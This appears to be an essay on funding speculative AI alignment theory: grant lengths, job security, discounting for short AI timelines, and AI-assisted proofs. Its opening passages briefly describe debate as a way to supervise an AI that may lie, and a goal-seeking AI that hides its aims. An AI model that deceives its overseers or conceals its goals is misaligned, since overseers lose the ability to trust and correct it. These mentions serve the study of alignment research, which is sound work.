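Debate is a proposed way to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors. Two copies of the AI argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which copy made the better case. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so each copy does best by being honest. A theorist can try to prove this under stated assumptions. But even if honesty is the best strategy, training may never lead the AI to it. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to do large-scale alignment theory, points out that debate is useless in that case. It hopes to prove that methods like debate become safe with enough training, but the proofs will rest on assumptions that real neural networks may not meet.

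Another question is when a system counts as pursuing a goal. A thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and one could even describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground. A definition broad enough to include the stone wouldn't help anyone spot a dangerous AI, but a very narrow one could miss an AI that hides its aims. Questions like this belong to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions.

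Nobody can yet run the decisive test of speculative alignment theory, because the systems it is meant for do not exist. A proof about debate can be correct and still not apply to any AI that a company builds. Researchers can spend years proving elegant theorems about a definition of a goal before somebody notices that the definition leaves out what matters. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but have to evaluate conceptual work mostly by thinking about it, which is a weaker check.

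### How long current awards last

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project together with other governments, companies and charities. The project's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). The recommended length was six to 24 months in general, and four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025)). Even a 24-month project is a year shorter than the median grant at large US universities.

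The other terms are strict too. The funders pay monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on milestones, and do not guarantee extra money. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. If the team cannot finish, the funders may ask for some of the money back unless there is a good reason. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI asks applicants for clearly defined objectives, tangible outputs and a track record, and it checks at the end whether the project achieved everything agreed. A theorist who discovers in the third month that the original question was the wrong one would have to renegotiate.

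In other respects the programme suits theorists well. UK AISI has no preference between theory and experiments, and it assigns each project an expert who usually talks to the researchers monthly. But UK AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so the first winners could not plan on a second award.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered funding for single projects, typically for six months to two years, along with start-up money for new academic laboratories and general support for existing organisations. It set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants who could work on other topics to do so. It also acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. Much of the most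 speculative work was therefore at a disadvantage in selection, regardless of how long the grants lasted.

Organisations now receive more funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a three-year renewal for the research group Epoch AI, a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $160 million for Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Neither condition requires researchers to prove a theorem early on. A handful of research directors at Resolution will have substantial autonomy over what their teams study, so a junior theorist's freedom will depend on their director.

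People who apply on their own usually get less time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small charity fund, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which adds that payments may be slow while the fund reorganises. *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, one of the fund's early calls for applications, suggested spending "a few months" on an open alignment problem and writing some blog posts about it. *RyanCarey's Shortform* put the norm at about 12 months, even for very capable individuals.

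Theory groups face similar limits. CoRAL, a research team led by Vanessa Kosoy, had funding until about the end of 2027, according to a mid-2026 update from its former host, ALTER (2026). Dovetail (2026), an agent foundations group, advertised ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics that it could extend if it had the money. An earlier Dovetail fellowship was initially three months long, and its organiser extended it by four months because it was going well (*Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*).

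None of these funders appears to promise anything like HHMI's lenient first review or its two years of wind-down money.

### What carries over from other fields

A grant to a laboratory scientist pays for equipment, materials and assistants. A theorist mostly needs a salary, so a five-year grant is close to a five-year job. This affects how to read Myers and Tham's survey, in which longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Unlike an assistant professor, a theorist who lives on grants has no tenure decision ahead, so a longer grant postpones when the job might end.

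That is a reason to expect longer grants to do more for these theorists than for assistant professors, but the survey doesn't support that expectation. The respondents most like independent theorists were academics outside the tenure system, and they became, if anything, less willing to take risks as the grant got longer. If this was because longer grants paid less per year, an alignment funder could avoid the problem by keeping the annual salary the same for longer grants, but nobody has tested this.

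Many alignment theorists are also junior. Dovetail accepts anyone from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. The European Research Council's grants may have led early-career winners to do more novel work, but a one-year grant from a small charity helps a career much less.

Theory may become more expensive. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which takes a lot of computing power, and thinks AI companies may share their newest models only with organisations that have good security. A theorist with a guaranteed salary but no access to these models could end up rather like the tenured cell biologist who has an office but cannot run experiments.

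Among the fields that Tripodi and colleagues studied, mathematics is the closest to alignment theory, and it is one of the five in which output fell after tenure. This is only a weak warning against offering alignment theorists permanent posts, because a publication record doesn't show whether output fell because proofs failed or because researchers lost interest. Alignment funders could make the two easier to tell apart by asking researchers for a written account of what went wrong. Resolution already treats evidence that alignment is difficult as a worthwhile result, and plans to publish openly by default.

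People who work on speculative alignment theory may also differ from the average mathematician. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Someone who does that probably needs little pressure to work hard on unusual ideas. For such people, job security matters more because it lets them stay in the field than because it encourages them to explore. But Murfet is one person, and advertising permanent posts will attract people who mainly want the security.

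HHMI's way of choosing people is harder to copy. Its investigators already had highly cited papers when they were appointed, and few people in a field as young as alignment have a comparable record. Resolution also describes a shortage of experienced researchers to found new groups. Funders can instead look for people who have succeeded in neighbouring subjects. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Many of them will presumably have tenure, and tenured professors were the group that responded to longer grants in the survey. However, people who can prove hard theorems may not know which theorems would make AI safer.

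In Manso's theory, forgiving failure also works well only with informed feedback and a reward for later success. AISI's expert advisers can supply the feedback, although in a small field the few people able to judge an idea may be committed to a rival one. The reward is harder to supply. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grant recommendations, a commenter noted that professors are rewarded partly with prestige and tenure, which the fund cannot provide. It can offer only money, and its rule of thumb for unproven people was to pay about 70% of what they could earn in industry.

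The obvious later reward is a longer grant or a better salary, but a researcher will discount that promise if the funder may not have the money in two years. A lenient one-year grant with nothing certain after it is close to a fixed wage, and in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, participants on a fixed wage searched less carefully than those promised a reward.

### Whether slow results arrive in time

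Medical research that takes ten years is usually still useful when it is finished, but alignment theory that takes that long might not be. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and Resolution plans around two to three years. A result could come after developers have built the system it was meant to make safe, or after a change in how they build AI has made the result irrelevant.

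Suppose a line of work has the same chance of becoming irrelevant each year. The table shows how much of its value a result keeps on average, depending on how long the work takes.

| Years until the result | 5% chance a year | 15% chance a year | 30% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% | 49% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | 32% | 8% |

If the annual chance is 15%, a result five years away keeps 44% of its value (0.85^5), and if it is 5%, the result keeps 77%. To be as good a choice as a two-year project, a five-year project has to be worth 17% more at an annual chance of 5%, 63% more at 15%, and nearly three times as much at 30%.

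HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. A benefit delayed that long would lose about half its value if discounted at 15% a year. Theorists might be quicker, since they have no laboratory to build and can post a paper as soon as they finish it. But they still have to learn a new subject and find out which questions are worth asking, and no study has measured how long that takes.

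A short horizon also weakens the case for forgiving failure. In the worked example from Manso's theory, a new method was worth trying under a forgiving funder if its chance of working was above one in three. If the second period comes five years after the first and each year carries a 15% risk, a success in the second period counts for only 0.44 of a success in the first, and the threshold rises to 41%. Under a funder who ends the grant after a failure, the threshold rises from 37.5% to about 42%. The range of success probabilities over which leniency changes the decision shrinks from about four percentage points to little more than one.

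Funders do not know the right rate, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for long projects. If a funder thinks 5% and 30% a year are equally likely, a five-year result keeps 47% of its value on average, compared with 38% at a flat 17.5%, the average of the two rates. More than four-fifths of that 47% comes from the possibility that the rate is low. Paying for five-year theory is therefore largely a bet that advanced AI will take longer than many people in the field expect. Coefficient Giving divides its effort similarly. One team plans for the next few years, while others spread their grants across different timelines.

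### When AI can prove the theorems

AI can now do much of the technical work. Resolution cites an AI model's recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A theorist who once needed a year to find out whether a conjecture was true may soon need a week.

Shortening each attempt could partly substitute for a longer grant. In the multi-period version of Manso's example, forgiving failure makes a new method worth trying when its chance of working is above 1 in *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of periods. If each attempt takes a year, a two-year grant has two periods and the threshold is one in three. If each takes a month, the same grant has 24 periods and the threshold falls to one in 25. With year-long attempts, a grant would have to last 24 years to reach that threshold.

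The gain depends on learning quickly that an attempt has failed. That will often be possible for a conjecture about debate, because an AI may find a proof or a counterexample, but it is much less likely for a definition of a goal. An AI could prove a hundred theorems from a bad definition in an afternoon, all of them correct. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says that current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers, who acquire it through long experience and close mentoring.

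When AI makes proofs easy to produce, output also becomes a worse guide to how well someone is working. A funder who counts theorems will reward people who choose questions that AI can answer easily. Holmström's argument then applies more strongly. When results are a poor measure, the funder has to look at the work itself, which here means reading the reasons for choosing one definition over another.

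### The case for long, secure posts

Carey argues for grants of two to five years, which would let people plan further ahead and reduce the time researchers and evaluators spend on applications. In Carey's view, the biggest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they want children. A field that offers only 12 months of funding at a time will lose some of these people, whatever the effect on risk-taking, and with them the experience that good judgement seems to require.

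Manso proved that short contracts are a poor way to pay for exploration, which supports the same conclusion. A theorist whose next application is due in nine months has good reason to pick a project that will produce a respectable post by then. A long salary commitment is also cheap by laboratory standards. At $150,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, five years of salary would cost $750,000, about what one NIH Pioneer Award paid out each year.

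A long post does not require slow projects, since a theorist with five secure years can test a new idea every month and drop most of them. The discounting example therefore counts against research that takes five years, and much less against employing someone for five years. It does imply that a funder should not expect to wait until the fifth year for the first useful result.

This argument's weakness is that nobody knows who should get the posts. HHMI's results came from people with outstanding records, and a five-year commitment to a newcomer could fund four years of work on a bad idea. Myers and Tham also found that more cautious professors valued extra time more, so long grants might attract the applicants least inclined to do speculative work.

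### The case for short, renewable grants

Short grants let a funder try many more people. In the replies to a proposal called *Alignment Fellowship*, one person describes paying a mathematics PhD about $12,000 for what was probably a year of study. The recipient went on to find "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models behave erratically. For a time, this work was among the most popular on the field's main forum. The same money would cover about a month of a $150,000 annual salary.

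That is one case, picked because it succeeded. The person who told the story credits the researcher's feeling that somebody believed in them, not insecurity, and considers that feeling a much stronger motive than worry about money. Either a small or a large grant can give someone that feeling.

Urgency is a better argument for short grants. If advanced AI is two or three years away, a five-year grant may continue after its question has stopped mattering, and a funder that has promised its money cannot move it to more urgent work. Short grants also limit the damage from poor selection, which matters most when applicants have little track record.

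But a grant can be too short for the funder to learn much from it. After ten weeks, a supervisor can see whether a fellow reasons carefully and learns quickly, but probably not whether their idea is any good. If renewal depends on visible progress, the fellows who do best will often be those who picked a problem they could answer quickly. The Alignment Project's milestones create a similar pressure, though they may do no harm when the question is well defined, such as whether a particular debate protocol has a flaw.

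### Combining short and long awards

A funder can use short grants to find people and longer ones to keep them. With enough money for 24 years of salary, it could pay 24 people for one year each, four people for six years each, or 12 people for one year and then three of them for another four years.

The third plan tests three times as many people as the second, and still gives some of them enough time to change direction and recover. But researchers must compete hard at the end of the first year, when only a quarter will be renewed. Manso's theory predicts that they will then avoid risks unless the reviewers visibly reward something other than early results. The reviewers could ask each researcher which ideas they gave up and why, and renew someone whose main idea had failed for an interesting reason. AISI's advisers could judge this well, as long as what they learned in the monthly calls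 was not also used to decide whether the researcher got paid.

Researchers whose awards are not renewed also need some protection, because someone who may be out of work in a month cannot risk an honest failure. In Ederer and Manso's game, paying people who were cut off seemed to restore part of the exploration that the threat of termination had discouraged. For a theorist, six months' salary would serve much the same purpose as HHMI's wind-down funding. The longer awards could let either side withdraw with a year's notice, so that a funder could respond if AI progress made the work pointless. At $150,000 a year, ending a five-year award after the first year would then cost another $150,000 instead of $600,000.

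The longest funding commitments now go mainly to organisations, which want experienced people. Resolution does not plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and worries that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. It has asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like posts for younger people with their own research programmes. Two or three years of salary with the freedom to change projects would suit such a post and cost far less than a new laboratory.

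A mixture of this kind fits the evidence better than permanent posts for everyone or a series of one-year grants. But the evidence comes from other fields, and alignment research may be too small a field to produce its own soon. If a funder randomly gave long terms to half of 60 grant winners and short terms to the rest, it could reliably detect an effect only if long terms raised the share starting risky projects from 50% to about 83%. Nothing in the studies of scientists suggests an effect anywhere near that large.
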